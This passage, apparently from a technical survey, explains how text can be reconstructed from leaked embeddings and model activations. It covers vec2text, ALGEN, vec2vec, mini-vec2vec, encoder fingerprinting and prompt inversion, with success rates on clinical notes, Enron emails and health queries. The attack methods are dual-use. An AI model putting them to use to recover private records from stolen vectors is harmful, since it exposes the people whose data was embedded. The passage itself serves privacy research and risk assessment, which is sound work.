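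### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Generative inversion makes one attempt and stops. The method that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, vec2text, uses the encoder to improve on the attempt. In symbols, the outsider has a leaked embedding e from an encoder φ and looks for the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e). Trying every text is impossible, so vec2text works towards it in steps:

1. A first model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, guesses a text from the leaked embedding.
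2. The outsider embeds that guess with the victim's encoder.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guessed text, and writes a better guess.
4. The outsider embeds the new guess and repeats the correction until the match stops improving.

One example is a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had his name and country right but his profession wrong, and it gave his birthplace as Erlangen and his birth date as 11 August 1974. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original embedding. The second guess corrected the year and the profession. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the sentence exactly, with a cosine similarity of 1.00.

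In the best-known result, vec2text exactly recovered 92 percent of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. This was a favourable case with GTR-base, an encoder that is now old. The training and test texts came from the same collection, and the search kept several candidate texts at every round. With only one candidate, exact recovery was 41 percent even after fifty rounds. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* also reports results for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which clearly show the effect of length.

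| Encoder | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | F1 for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |

The average cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the leaked one was 0.99 in all three rows. For the longer texts, vec2text came very close to the right vector but got the wording wrong, as one would expect if many different wordings have nearly the same embedding.

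*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the vec2text experiments and got similar scores after one round of correction, such as a token F1 of 79 compared with the original 80. Morris and colleagues also tested vec2text on clinical notes, again cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. It recovered 89 percent of full names but only 26 percent of whole notes. Some near misses, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson", could still be useful to an outsider. Vec2text did worst on specialist terms like "hypoxic".

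For longer documents, an outsider may recover only the gist. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to reconstruct abstracts of clinical trials, 304 tokens long on average, from single embeddings. The embeddings of the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.87 with those of the originals, compared with 0.70 for the published vec2text model and 0.77 for vec2text after further training on such abstracts. The two methods used different encoders, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A high cosine similarity also doesn't mean that the doses and patient numbers are right.

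Ondov and colleagues also split the abstracts into sections, embedded each one, and used vec2text to reconstruct them separately. This raised vec2text's score to 0.82. Systems that retrieve documents for a language model often store them in short chunks to improve search, which also makes the embeddings easier to invert.

### Three encoders and five kinds of text

The 92 percent figure is from 2023, and companies have since moved to newer encoders. Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text separately for GTR-base, Mistral's mistral-embed and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using about 8.8 million web passages. Training for all three took about 155 hours on five graphics processors. They then tested vec2text on 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

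| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are well below 92 percent, but GTR-base, the encoder from the 2023 result, has the lowest rates of the three, so they don't show that newer encoders are safer. The rates are more likely lower because the attack was weaker and the text less familiar. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction with one candidate at a time, and none of their test texts came from the training collection.

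The health-related texts were questions and requests that people had put to a chatbot, not patient records. Many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which probably made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how well their models would guess without any embedding, so we can't say how much of the wording came from the pattern. But an exact match also requires the name of the disease, which the pattern doesn't supply.

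The last row is less reassuring than it looks for a company like Cursor, which stores embeddings of code, because the models were trained on web passages and a model trained on code might do better. The snippets were also only a line or two long.

Each figure comes from one training run per encoder. With a sample of 800 texts, the 47.4 percent figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a second training run could move it further. The large gap between OpenAI's encoder and GTR-base on health questions is unlikely to come from the choice of texts, but the gap between 6 and 7 percent on code is too small to be meaningful. The method recovered the most text from the encoder with the longest vectors, but the three encoders differ in too many other ways to attribute this to vector length. Another method might also rank them differently.

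Prose reconstructions that weren't exact were mostly close. On BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, they scored above 87 out of 100 for every encoder and every kind of prose. This is good evidence that the gist survives, but weak evidence about names and numbers, which Elaasar and Lopes did not score separately.

### Getting by with fewer pairs

Vec2text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings for each encoder. An outsider who can query the encoder can make these pairs cheaply. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million passages with OpenAI's encoder at $35 in 2023. But the outsider must then train two models and keep querying the encoder while reconstructing each text. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly small model that trains on the embeddings of two million texts and can then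 invert new embeddings without querying the encoder.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, avoid training a new model for each encoder. The outsider trains one text generator on the embeddings of an encoder he owns, using public text. To use it on someone else's embeddings, he needs some leaked texts together with their leaked vectors. He embeds the same texts with his own encoder and looks for the matrix W that best turns the leaked vectors v₁, v₂, ... into his own vectors a₁, a₂, ... by minimising

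Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

Finding W is an ordinary least squares problem, which a computer solves in one step. The attacker can then multiply any other leaked vector by W and pass the result to his generator. ALGEN is thus already a form of translation that uses known pairs to find the map.

The scores use Rouge-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the original and the reconstruction, even with other words in between. Random vectors scored 7. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two of OpenAI's encoders. Its generator scored only 54 on the embeddings it was trained for, so the generator limited the score more than the map did. ALGEN recovered names and dates much less well, with an F1 of 22 for named entities from OpenAI embeddings.

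It also did worse on unfamiliar material, scoring between 15 and 22 when the generator had trained on one collection of English text and the victim's texts came from another. Across languages, it sometimes kept the gist but changed the language. For example, it turned a French description of an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon".

Chen and colleagues say that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, but the score with one pair was about 10, barely above random. With one pair, the standard least-squares solution sends every new vector v to (v · v₁ / ‖v₁‖²) a₁. Every translated vector then lies along the embedding of the one leaked text, and only its length and sign depend on the text the outsider wants to read, which may explain the low score. More pairs add more directions, and with about 30 the score passed 20. In general,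 fixing the map uniquely takes at least as many pairs as a leaked vector has entries, so a thousand pairs are too few for an encoder with 1,536 dimensions. They work anyway, which suggests that the texts vary mostly along a smaller number of directions.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need leaked pairs. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), a language model proposes sentences, and the outsider queries the victim's encoder for their vectors. Each query produces a new pair, which he uses to update a linear map from his own encoder's space to the victim's. The map lets him judge candidate sentences with his own encoder. *Zero2Text* fits the map by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries, to keep those entries from becoming extreme when there are only a few pairs.

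| Method | Queries to the victim's encoder | Leaked pairs of texts and vectors | What the outsider fits for each encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative inversion | To make training pairs | None, if he can query | A text generator |
| Vec2text | To make training pairs and check each guess | None, if he can query | Two text generators |
| ALGEN | None, if he has leaked pairs | Up to about 1,000 | A linear map |
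| Zero2Text | Throughout the attack | None | A linear map |

Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing leaked vectors but not their texts. Its least-squares step does need texts, but an outsider with query access could supply their own. Either way, none of the four methods works on vectors alone.

### Finding out which encoder a system uses

A company that keeps its choice of encoder secret may still be vulnerable to these attacks. Raelijohn and colleagues showed in July 2026 that search results can reveal which encoder a system uses. In their setting, an outsider can run searches and see which documents are returned, but not their order, scores or any vectors. He also has a copy of the documents and a list of encoders the system might be using.

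He sends the same question to the system and to each encoder on his list, then rules out any encoder that returns a different set of documents than the system did. The list shrinks quickly because even encoders with broadly similar geometry often return different documents as the three nearest to a question. In a test with 13 open encoders and 7,433 automatically written questions, 1,249 of the questions were each enough to identify the right encoder when the system returned three documents. That number rose to 4,547 when the system returned five, since larger sets have more chances to differ. The method also distinguished between three encoders in AnythingLLM, a ready-made program for answering questions from documents.

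This method doesn't reconstruct text by itself, and it applies only to some systems. If the documents are public, any private information is in the users' questions. Raelijohn and colleagues consider a homework service where pupils might mention a relative's illness. An outsider who had identified the encoder would still have to obtain the embeddings of those questions. The test didn't include closed encoders such as OpenAI's or vary how a system splits its documents into chunks. An outsider who guessed the chunks wrongly might rule out the correct encoder.

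### Without access to the encoder

If the encoder is private as well as unknown, the outsider can't make pairs of texts and embeddings, so he can't train an inversion model or fit a map. He also can't confirm that a suspected text is in the database or get the feedback that vec2text depends on. Morris and colleagues compared a corrector that received the embedding of its latest guess with one that did not. After fifty rounds, the first had recovered 52 percent of texts exactly and the second 4.2 percent, and even the second had been trained on pairs that the encoder produced.

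Leaked pairs can partly make up for this. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), Huang, Tsai and colleagues used a small leaked set to train a surrogate model that imitates the hidden encoder, and used the surrogate to learn to invert embeddings. Chen and colleagues report that the leaked set held 8,000 pairs. According to figures quoted by Raelijohn and colleagues, the surrogate raised Rouge-L from 14 to 22 on questions from Wikipedia with OpenAI embeddings, compared with training generative inversion directly. That is enough to recover some phrases, but seldom a whole sentence.

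An attacker who has stolen only vectors lacks even those pairs. To use any of these methods, he must first translate the vectors into the space of an encoder he owns, as vec2vec attempts to do.

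## Translating embeddings from an unknown model

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, needs neither access to the victim's encoder nor any leaked texts, unlike the attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compared. It learns to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of an encoder the outsider owns, using a set of vectors from each encoder. The two sets are made from different texts. The method is therefore a demanding test of the second premise, that an outsider can undo the difference between two models with data he could have. Jha and colleagues also tried to extract information from the translated vectors, which tests the third premise, that translated vectors retain enough information to reveal data.

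### Matching points without labels

Two sets of vectors can contain enough information to match them even if nobody knows any of the pairs. In the earlier example, model A places three texts at 0, 37 and 90 degrees, and model B has the same arrangement after a quarter turn. An outsider who has both models' vectors in shuffled order can still compute each vector's cosines with the other two from the same model. The turn doesn't change these cosines, so the outsider can use them to match the vectors.

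| Text | Its two cosines if the second text is at 37° | Its two cosines if the second text is at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 and 0 | 0.71 and 0 |
| Second | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Third | 0.6 and 0 | 0.71 and 0 |

At 37 degrees, each text has a different pair of cosines, so the outsider can match all three vectors and work out the rotation. At 45 degrees, the middle text is equally close to the other two, so the first and third texts have the same pair of cosines. The outsider can match the vectors in two ways that both fit perfectly, one implying a rotation and the other a reflection.

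Larger collections also need some asymmetry. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) fitted rotations between image classifiers without known pairs of vectors, then fed one network's rotated vectors into the later layers of the other. On handwritten digits, the combined network was right 96.6 percent of the time, against 96.8 percent for a rotation fitted with 1,024 known pairs. On a harder set with 100 kinds of object, the figures were 31.2 and 34.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the method works better when the vectors have less symmetry. For more complex spaces, such as those of CLIP and of word vectors, they often still needed known pairs.

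*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows mathematically that simple statistics cannot supply the missing information. Whitening a set of vectors shifts and rescales it so that its average is zero and it spreads equally in all directions. Any rotation of the whitened set has the same averages and covariances, so these can't reveal which rotation is right. Finer structure, such as dense clusters where many texts share a topic, can reveal it.

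The three-text example is easier than a thief's problem, because both models embedded the same texts. A thief's own texts differ from the stolen ones, so none of his vectors is the exact counterpart of a leaked one. He has to match the overall shapes of the two collections of vectors and hope that the resulting map is also accurate for individual texts.

### From words to whole texts

Researchers first worked on this problem to translate words between languages. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors trained separately on different languages had similar geometry, and they used a small starter dictionary to fit a linear map from one language to the other. Later methods needed no dictionary. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into two groups. Some train a map until a second network can't distinguish the translated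 vectors from genuine ones. Others search directly for the matches and map that together fit best.

Words are easier to match than texts. Dar (2025) explains in *mini-vec2vec* that a language has a limited vocabulary, most words have a counterpart in the other language, and word frequency gives a further clue. In contrast, nobody can list all possible sentences, and two collections of documents may have none in common. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Pairwise to Collective* that even with words, the search for a map can fail when a good linear map exists.

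Jha and colleagues nevertheless expected the approach to work for whole texts, based on a conjecture they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, neural networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input converge on a common representation space, even if their architectures and training data differ, and it is possible to learn a translation between them without any known pairs.

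The original Platonic hypothesis is about how similar models become. The strong version adds that someone can find the map between them from that similarity alone, so it can be false even if a perfect map exists. It is also narrower, since it doesn't cover a language model paired with a vision model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that different kinds of embeddings share semantic structure but rejects the original hypothesis as unmotivated.

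### How vec2vec learns a translation

Vec2vec consists of several small neural networks. Two of them map vectors into a shared intermediate space, one from the source model and one from the receiving model. Two more map vectors out of the shared space, one to each model. To translate a vector, the outsider maps it from the source model into the shared space, then from the shared space to the receiving model. F₁ is this translation, and F₂ is the translation in the opposite direction.

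Training has three main aims. The first is to make translated vectors look like genuine vectors from the receiving model. Another network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the two apart, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies. Vec2vec uses discriminators in both models' spaces and in the shared space.

The second aim, cycle consistency, is that a vector should survive the round trip. If the outsider translates it into the other model's space and back again, it should end up where it started. Training therefore tries to make this quantity small:

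L_cycle = E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

Here x is a vector from the source model, y is a vector from the receiving model, and E is the average over all vectors of that kind. The formula doesn't require known pairs because it never compares x with the receiving model's vector for the same text.

The third aim is to preserve the relations between vectors, so that two vectors with a high dot product before translation still have one afterwards. A smaller additional term penalises the network if a vector changes when it is mapped into the shared space and back.

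None of these aims would be enough alone. Any rotation passes the round-trip test if F₂ reverses it, and any rotation preserves dot products, so the second and third aims can't identify the right rotation. The discriminators have to do that. But a flexible network could satisfy a discriminator by producing a realistic set of vectors with the texts in the wrong places, such as heart disease where tax law should be. The other two aims make this much harder. In the symmetric example with the middle text at 45 degrees, even all three aims together would not be enough, because swapping the first and third texts satisfies all of them.

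The experiments support this reasoning. When Jha and colleagues translated from the encoder GTE to the encoder GTR, the full method matched 91 percent of texts correctly. It matched almost none when they left out any one of cycle consistency, the preservation of relations, the discriminators in the shared space or their tuning of the training settings.

### How close the translations came

Jha and colleagues trained their translators on Natural Questions, a collection of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of encoders, they embedded a million passages with one encoder and a million different passages with the other. Three of their five main encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, descend from BERT. GTR comes from the T5 family and Granite from the RoBERTa family.

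They then tested each translator on new texts, which they embedded with both encoders. For each translated vector, they found the closest of the receiving model's vectors for thousands of texts. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translated vectors whose closest match came from the same text. The table gives the range across pairs of encoders.

| Test | Cosine with the correct vector | Top-1 accuracy | Candidates |
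|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, same family | 0.78–0.92 | 99–100% | 8,192 |
| Natural Questions, different families | 0.74–0.87 | 82–100% | 8,192 |
| Tweets, different families | 0.67–0.85 | 53–100% | 800 |
| Medical records, different families | 0.66–0.85 | 1–60% | 8,192 |
| Natural Questions, text encoder to CLIP | 0.62–0.78 | 0–35% | 8,192 |
| Natural Questions, CLIP to text encoder | 0.67–0.75 | 0–72% | 8,192 |

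Untranslated vectors from models in different families match no better than chance. Optimal transport, a standard technique for matching two sets of points, had a top-1 accuracy of 0 percent to two decimal places, even though Jha and colleagues gave it vectors of the same texts from both models. Compared with these baselines, 82 to 100 percent is strong evidence for the second premise, at least for texts like those in the training collection.

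The high cosines overstate how well the translation works. The highest in the main results, 0.92, comes from translating Stella's vectors into GTE's space, but those two encoders are so closely related that their vectors can be matched without translation. Between families, the highest was 0.87, also in GTE's space, where optimal transport reached 0.85 while matching almost nothing correctly. Dar's explanation is that all of an encoder's vectors share a large common part, their average, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. For medical records translated from GTR to E5, the average cosine was 0.82, but the top-1 accuracy was 1 percent.

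The medical records are the hardest text in the table and the closest to the clinic's notes. In half of the 14 directions between families, top-1 accuracy was 12 percent or less. This is still far above chance (about 0.01 percent), but a thief could not rely on it to identify individual notes.

CLIP can embed both images and captions, but this test used it only for text. Translation from CLIP worked fairly well into Granite's space, at 72 percent, but not at all into GTE's. Jha and colleagues also translated Granite's caption embeddings into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images. The right image was among the first 16 results for 23 percent of captions, compared with 75 percent when CLIP embedded the captions itself.

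A difference in size was less of an obstacle. One test paired GTE with an encoder from the Qwen family that has 37 times as many parameters. Top-1 accuracy was 92 percent in one direction and 88 percent in the other, though with only 1,024 candidates to choose from. Training took 20 days on one graphics processor.

The number of leaked vectors also matters. Jha and colleagues retrained the GTE-to-GTR translator with a million GTR vectors but fewer GTE vectors, as if the outsider had many vectors of his own but had stolen only a small database.

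| GTE vectors for training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

A database of ten thousand notes would therefore have been too small for vec2vec, but fifty thousand would have been nearly as useful as a million.

### A linear map in ten minutes

Dar suspected that the map between two text encoders was simple enough to find without discriminators. His method, mini-vec2vec, looks for a single linear map that is close to a rotation. It first subtracts each model's average vector and groups that model's vectors into a small number of clusters. It then matches cluster centres across the two models by comparing the cosines between centres within each model, much as the outsider did with the three texts. Clusters are useful here because two large collections can cover the same themes even if they share no documents.

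Mini-vec2vec then describes every vector by its cosines with the matched centres, which makes vectors from the two models comparable. It pairs each source vector with an average of the receiving vectors whose descriptions are most similar. These pairs are approximate but accurate enough to fit a first rotation. The method applies this rotation, finds better pairs among the translated vectors' nearest neighbours, refits the rotation, and repeats.

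Dar tested the same five text encoders on the same collection, with about 26,000 vectors from each encoder in a pair. Top-1 accuracy was between 96 and 100 percent in all 20 directions. For E5 to GTR, vec2vec's weakest direction, Dar's method reached 96 percent, compared with 82 percent for vec2vec. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while most of the vec2vec translators needed between one and seven days on a graphics processor. Dar took the vec2vec figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the method, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the difference in computing time is too large to be explained this way.

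Jha and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well translation between models can work. The mini-vec2vec results support this claim for matching texts. The method did well with fewer vectors than vec2vec seemed to need, which suggests that the shortage of data was a problem for vec2vec's training method rather than a limit set by the geometry of the embeddings. Dar did not try to extract information from the translated vectors, so his results don't show whether extraction would also improve.

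Translated vectors can also be imprecise even when matching accuracy is high. After mini-vec2vec had subtracted the average vectors, the cosine between a translated vector and the correct one was between 0.49 and 0.60 for encoders from different families, which is an angle of 53 to 61 degrees. Unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so a translation can be 60 degrees off and still be closer to the right vector than to thousands of others. That is good enough to pick a text out of a list, but a thief has no such list and has to recover the text from the vector itself.

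### What the translated vectors revealed

Jha and colleagues first tried to infer attributes. They embedded a list of possible labels with the receiving encoder and chose the labels whose vectors were closest to each translated vector. For the medical records, the list contained 2,673 disease descriptions. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the ten closest labels applied to the record.

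| Vectors compared with the disease labels | Encoders from different families | Encoders from the same family |
|---|---|---|
| Translated by vec2vec | 0.09–0.36 | 0.36–0.90 |
| Untranslated | 0.03–0.20 | 0.40–0.98 |
| Records and labels from one encoder | 0.76–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |

Between families, the translated vectors did better than the untranslated ones in 12 of the 14 directions. Some medical information therefore survives translation, even about conditions such as alveolar periostitis, a term that never appears in the translators' training data. But the last row shows that even for the best pair of families, all ten suggestions were wrong for 64 percent of the records. Some of the successes are probably luck, since untranslated vectors from an unrelated encoder scored as high as 0.20.

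Within the BERT family, translation made the results worse in all six directions. From GTE to E5, for instance, the score fell from 0.63 without translation to 0.37 with it. An outsider who had an encoder closely related to the victim's would do better without vec2vec. The high scores in that column are evidence of compatibility between related encoders rather than of vec2vec's effectiveness.

Translation compared more favourably on tweets. Jha and colleagues made one guess for each tweet from a list of 19 topics. Guesses from translated vectors were right 24 to 38 percent of the time, about as often as when one encoder handled both the tweets and the topics. Translation therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy was low even without it.

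They then tried to invert the embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a former energy company whose internal correspondence is public. After translating the emails' vectors, they applied the inversion method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, which requires only the ability to query the receiving encoder. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to compare each reconstruction with the original and classify whether it leaked any information. By this measure, as many as 80 percent of the emails leaked information for some pairs of encoders.

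The 80 percent figure needs a cautious reading. The judge answered yes whether a reconstruction revealed a name or only the general subject. One email said that an expense report was ready for approval, and its reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. Another email, addressed to John, was about that day's trades, and its reconstruction referred to future transactions and "John G". Both reconstructions reveal something, and the second would help someone looking for John's emails, but neither comes near the original wording. A generic business email might also earn some yes answers by chance, which one could measure by asking the judge to compare each email with the reconstruction of a different one. The figure also comes from the most successful pairs, and with only 50 emails, it has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

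Translated embeddings are probably too imprecise to recover exact wording. In the vec2text example about the glass artist, the first guess got several facts wrong, yet its embedding had a cosine of 0.85 with the original's. Translations into GTR's space from other model families had average cosines between 0.74 and 0.82, so the translation error is larger than the difference between a correct sentence and one with several wrong facts. The experiments therefore support the third premise for topics, some names and some diagnoses, but not for passwords or account numbers.

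### What a real outsider would lack

In the main experiments, both sets of training vectors came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. The texts differed, but the mix of topics was the same, so the two sets had clusters in the same places and in similar proportions. A thief with a hospital's vectors doesn't know the exact mix of topics in the database. He could embed public medical articles with his own encoder, but the articles would differ from clinical notes in style and emphasis.

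The test on medical records does not resolve this objection. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on Wikipedia-style text from both encoders, then applied them to the records. A thief would need many Wikipedia-style vectors from the hospital's unknown encoder to do the same, but he has only its vectors for clinical notes, so he would have to train on those. That might help, because the translator would learn from the kind of text it has to translate, or it might fail, because the thief's own text collection wouldn't match the notes. Schnaus and colleagues found some evidence that mismatched collections can work. They could still find a rough map between images and text when the images and captions came from different datasets.

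Vec2vec's training is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators for a pair of related encoders and 15 for an unrelated pair, each from a different random starting point and with a fixed limit on training time. A top-1 accuracy of 80 percent was reached by 14 of the translators for the related pair but only 3 of those for the unrelated pair. (The paper lists the same two encoders for both sets, apparently by mistake.) An outsider could try repeatedly, however. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one good translator.

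Jha and colleagues selected the best of several runs, and they had known pairs with which to measure accuracy. A thief would have no such pairs, so he would have to pick out a good translator by how well the two sets of vectors seem to fit each other. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that a good fit usually indicated a good translator in their experiments. Yin and colleagues tested this on 161 translators between image and text encoders, 124 of which were failures. A randomly chosen success had a better fit than a randomly chosen failure 87 percent of the time.

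They could raise this to 97 percent by checking whether other pairs of encoders supported the same matches. That check requires vectors from several encoders for the same items on both sides, and a stolen database normally holds vectors from only one. On radiology images and molecules, each paired with descriptions, maps that did no better than chance fitted better than maps made with known pairs, so a longer search for a better fit would only have led further from the right answer.

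The same difficulty affects mini-vec2vec, though less severely. Dar found that it sometimes produced a poorer map between GTR and GTE, with a top-1 accuracy of about 90 percent, and he corrected this by changing the number of clusters for that pair. An outsider wouldn't have seen the low accuracy that prompted the change.

### Replications and failures in 2026

Most tests published in 2026 moved on to models that have less in common than two text encoders do. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match images with captions using seven vision models and three language models. They measured the share of captions that ranked above the correct one for an image, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Vec2vec was generally close to chance, and mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223. Their own method, GeoWarP, also starts by matching clusters and averaged 0.154. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images,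 scored 0.0006.

Yin and colleagues repeated this comparison with five random starting points for each of the 21 pairs of models, and counted a result above 0.05 as a failure. Vec2vec failed in all 105 cases, mini-vec2vec in 102 and GeoWarP in 68. The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers only models with the same kind of input and the same objective, so these failures don't contradict it. But they show how much vec2vec depends on the similarity of the two models, and are consistent with its poor results with CLIP.

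Schnaus and colleagues also found that geometric similarity, measured by scores such as CKA, predicted well whether the search would succeed. The owner of the database could compute CKA to estimate how exposed an encoder is to this kind of attack, though a thief can't compute it from stolen vectors alone.

Yin and colleagues largely solved the problem for images and captions. They combined the vectors from seven vision models into one space and those from three language models into another, then looked for a single map between the two. This worked in all 105 cases, with an average score of 0.0099. The improvement came from having vectors from several models for each image and each text. An outsider could easily get these for his own texts, but not for the victim's.

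In the same study, the researchers also ran a test with text on both sides. They embedded half of a set of TED talk transcripts in English and the other half in Chinese, using five encoders for each language. When they ran GeoWarP on one pair of encoders at a time, the average score was 0.277, which is closer to chance than to a perfect match. With pooling, the score was 0.0018, and a search with an English sentence returned its Chinese translation first 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for a map fitted with known pairs. So a good map existed, but GeoWarP often missed it when using a single pair of encoders. Jha and colleagues, like Dar, tested English text on both sides, so their success rates may not hold for a database in another language.

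In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) applied mini-vec2vec to brain scans instead of model embeddings. The scans came from eight people who had looked at photographs. The researchers turned each person's scans into vectors and looked for rotations between people without using any photograph that two people had both seen. On 515 shared photographs kept for testing, a translated vector's closest match was the right one 78 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for rotations fitted with known pairs. The result depended on how the clustering started, so they produced ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and kept those that agreed best across the group. As in the text experiments, the inputs on both sides came from the same collection.

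*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares distances between the same texts in the embedding spaces of newer commercial encoders from Mistral and OpenAI. In one collection, the two encoders' distances had a correlation above 0.8 for texts that were close together, but almost zero for texts that were far apart. A single rotation preserves all distances, so it can't accurately translate between two spaces whose long distances differ. It may still be good enough to find the right text among thousands, as in Dar's tests, but these results are a reason to doubt that better training alone would make such translations precise.

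Their own method relies on a few known pairs instead of a global map. They start with 15 texts for which they have both encoders' vectors, and describe every other vector by its distances to these texts. Vectors with similar descriptions become new pairs, which help to find more. When 30 percent of the combined texts were in both databases, the method found 80 to 96 percent of the shared texts, depending on the encoders and the collection, and 77 to 83 percent of the links it proposed were correct. With 30 known pairs, it also found 69 percent of the shared texts in a collection of 5.4 million documents.

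*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) likewise uses 100 to 500 known pairs as reference points for matching images with captions. A thief who obtains even a handful of texts along with the vectors is therefore in a much better position than the outsider in the vec2vec experiments. Chen, Cao and colleagues intend their method for merging databases, and it doesn't reconstruct unknown text. But someone who used it on a stolen database would learn which of his own documents it contained, without querying the encoder that made the vectors.

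## Recovering prompts from leaked activations

Leaked activations contain more information than leaked embeddings because a language model computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. Researchers have recovered most of a prompt more than 4,000 tokens long from the activations of a single layer. But in nearly all such experiments, the attacker could run the model that produced the activations, so they didn't need to translate between models.

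### A vector for every token

In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. An outsider with the model can therefore recover the clinic's note, "Patient reports chest pain since Tuesday", one token at a time from left to right. He tries tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps it, and does the same for the second. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an eight-token note takes at most about a million trials. Guessing the whole note at once would mean searching about 7 × 10⁴⁰ possibilities.

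Later activations also contain information about earlier text. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a test in which a family name came just before a passage, but the developers saved the model's internal state only for the passage. When the model answered questions using that saved state, it produced the name in 35 of 100 cases. Removing the vectors of the sensitive words is therefore not enough to remove the information.

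### Who receives them

In split inference, the user's device runs a model's first layers and a server runs the rest. This lets a phone use a model too big for its memory and lets the model's owner keep most of the weights private. Fan and Wang tested whether it also protects the user's text from a server that follows the protocol but tries to recover the text from the activations it receives. They assumed that the server knows all the weights, including those on the device.

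Computers owned by different strangers can also share the work of running one model. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these arrangements mostly use public models, so every participant can know all the weights. Outside auditors may also inspect activations for signs of factual errors or misuse, according to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

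Key-value caches raise the same question. At each layer, the model multiplies a token's activation by two weight matrices to get its key and its value, so the cache retains much of what was in the activation. Systems also store caches for reuse, whereas they normally discard activations. (A separate leak, which *CachePrune* (2026) describes, needs no access to the vectors. If users share a cache, a stranger can submit a guess and infer from a faster reply that someone else has sent the same text.)

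### Three properties behind the word "invertible"

Claims that activations are "invertible" can mean different things:

- Injectivity: two different prompts never produce the same activations.
- Practical invertibility: someone can find the prompt with a realistic amount of computing.
- Robust invertibility: they can still find it after rounding or noise has changed the activations.

Even if different prompts always produce different activations, recovering a prompt from its activations may not be practical. For example, no one has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, a standard digital fingerprint, yet no one can reconstruct an arbitrary file from its hash.

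Whether a model can be inverted also depends on which inputs are allowed. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that typical language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because several of their operations can map different vectors to the same result. The situation is different when the only inputs are sequences of real tokens, because there are finitely many of these up to any given length, and they occupy isolated points in a continuous space.

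### The proof that prompts do not collide

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard language models are almost surely injective on such sequences. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final-layer activation for a prompt s in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. The proof has four steps:

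1. The model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on a page has no area.
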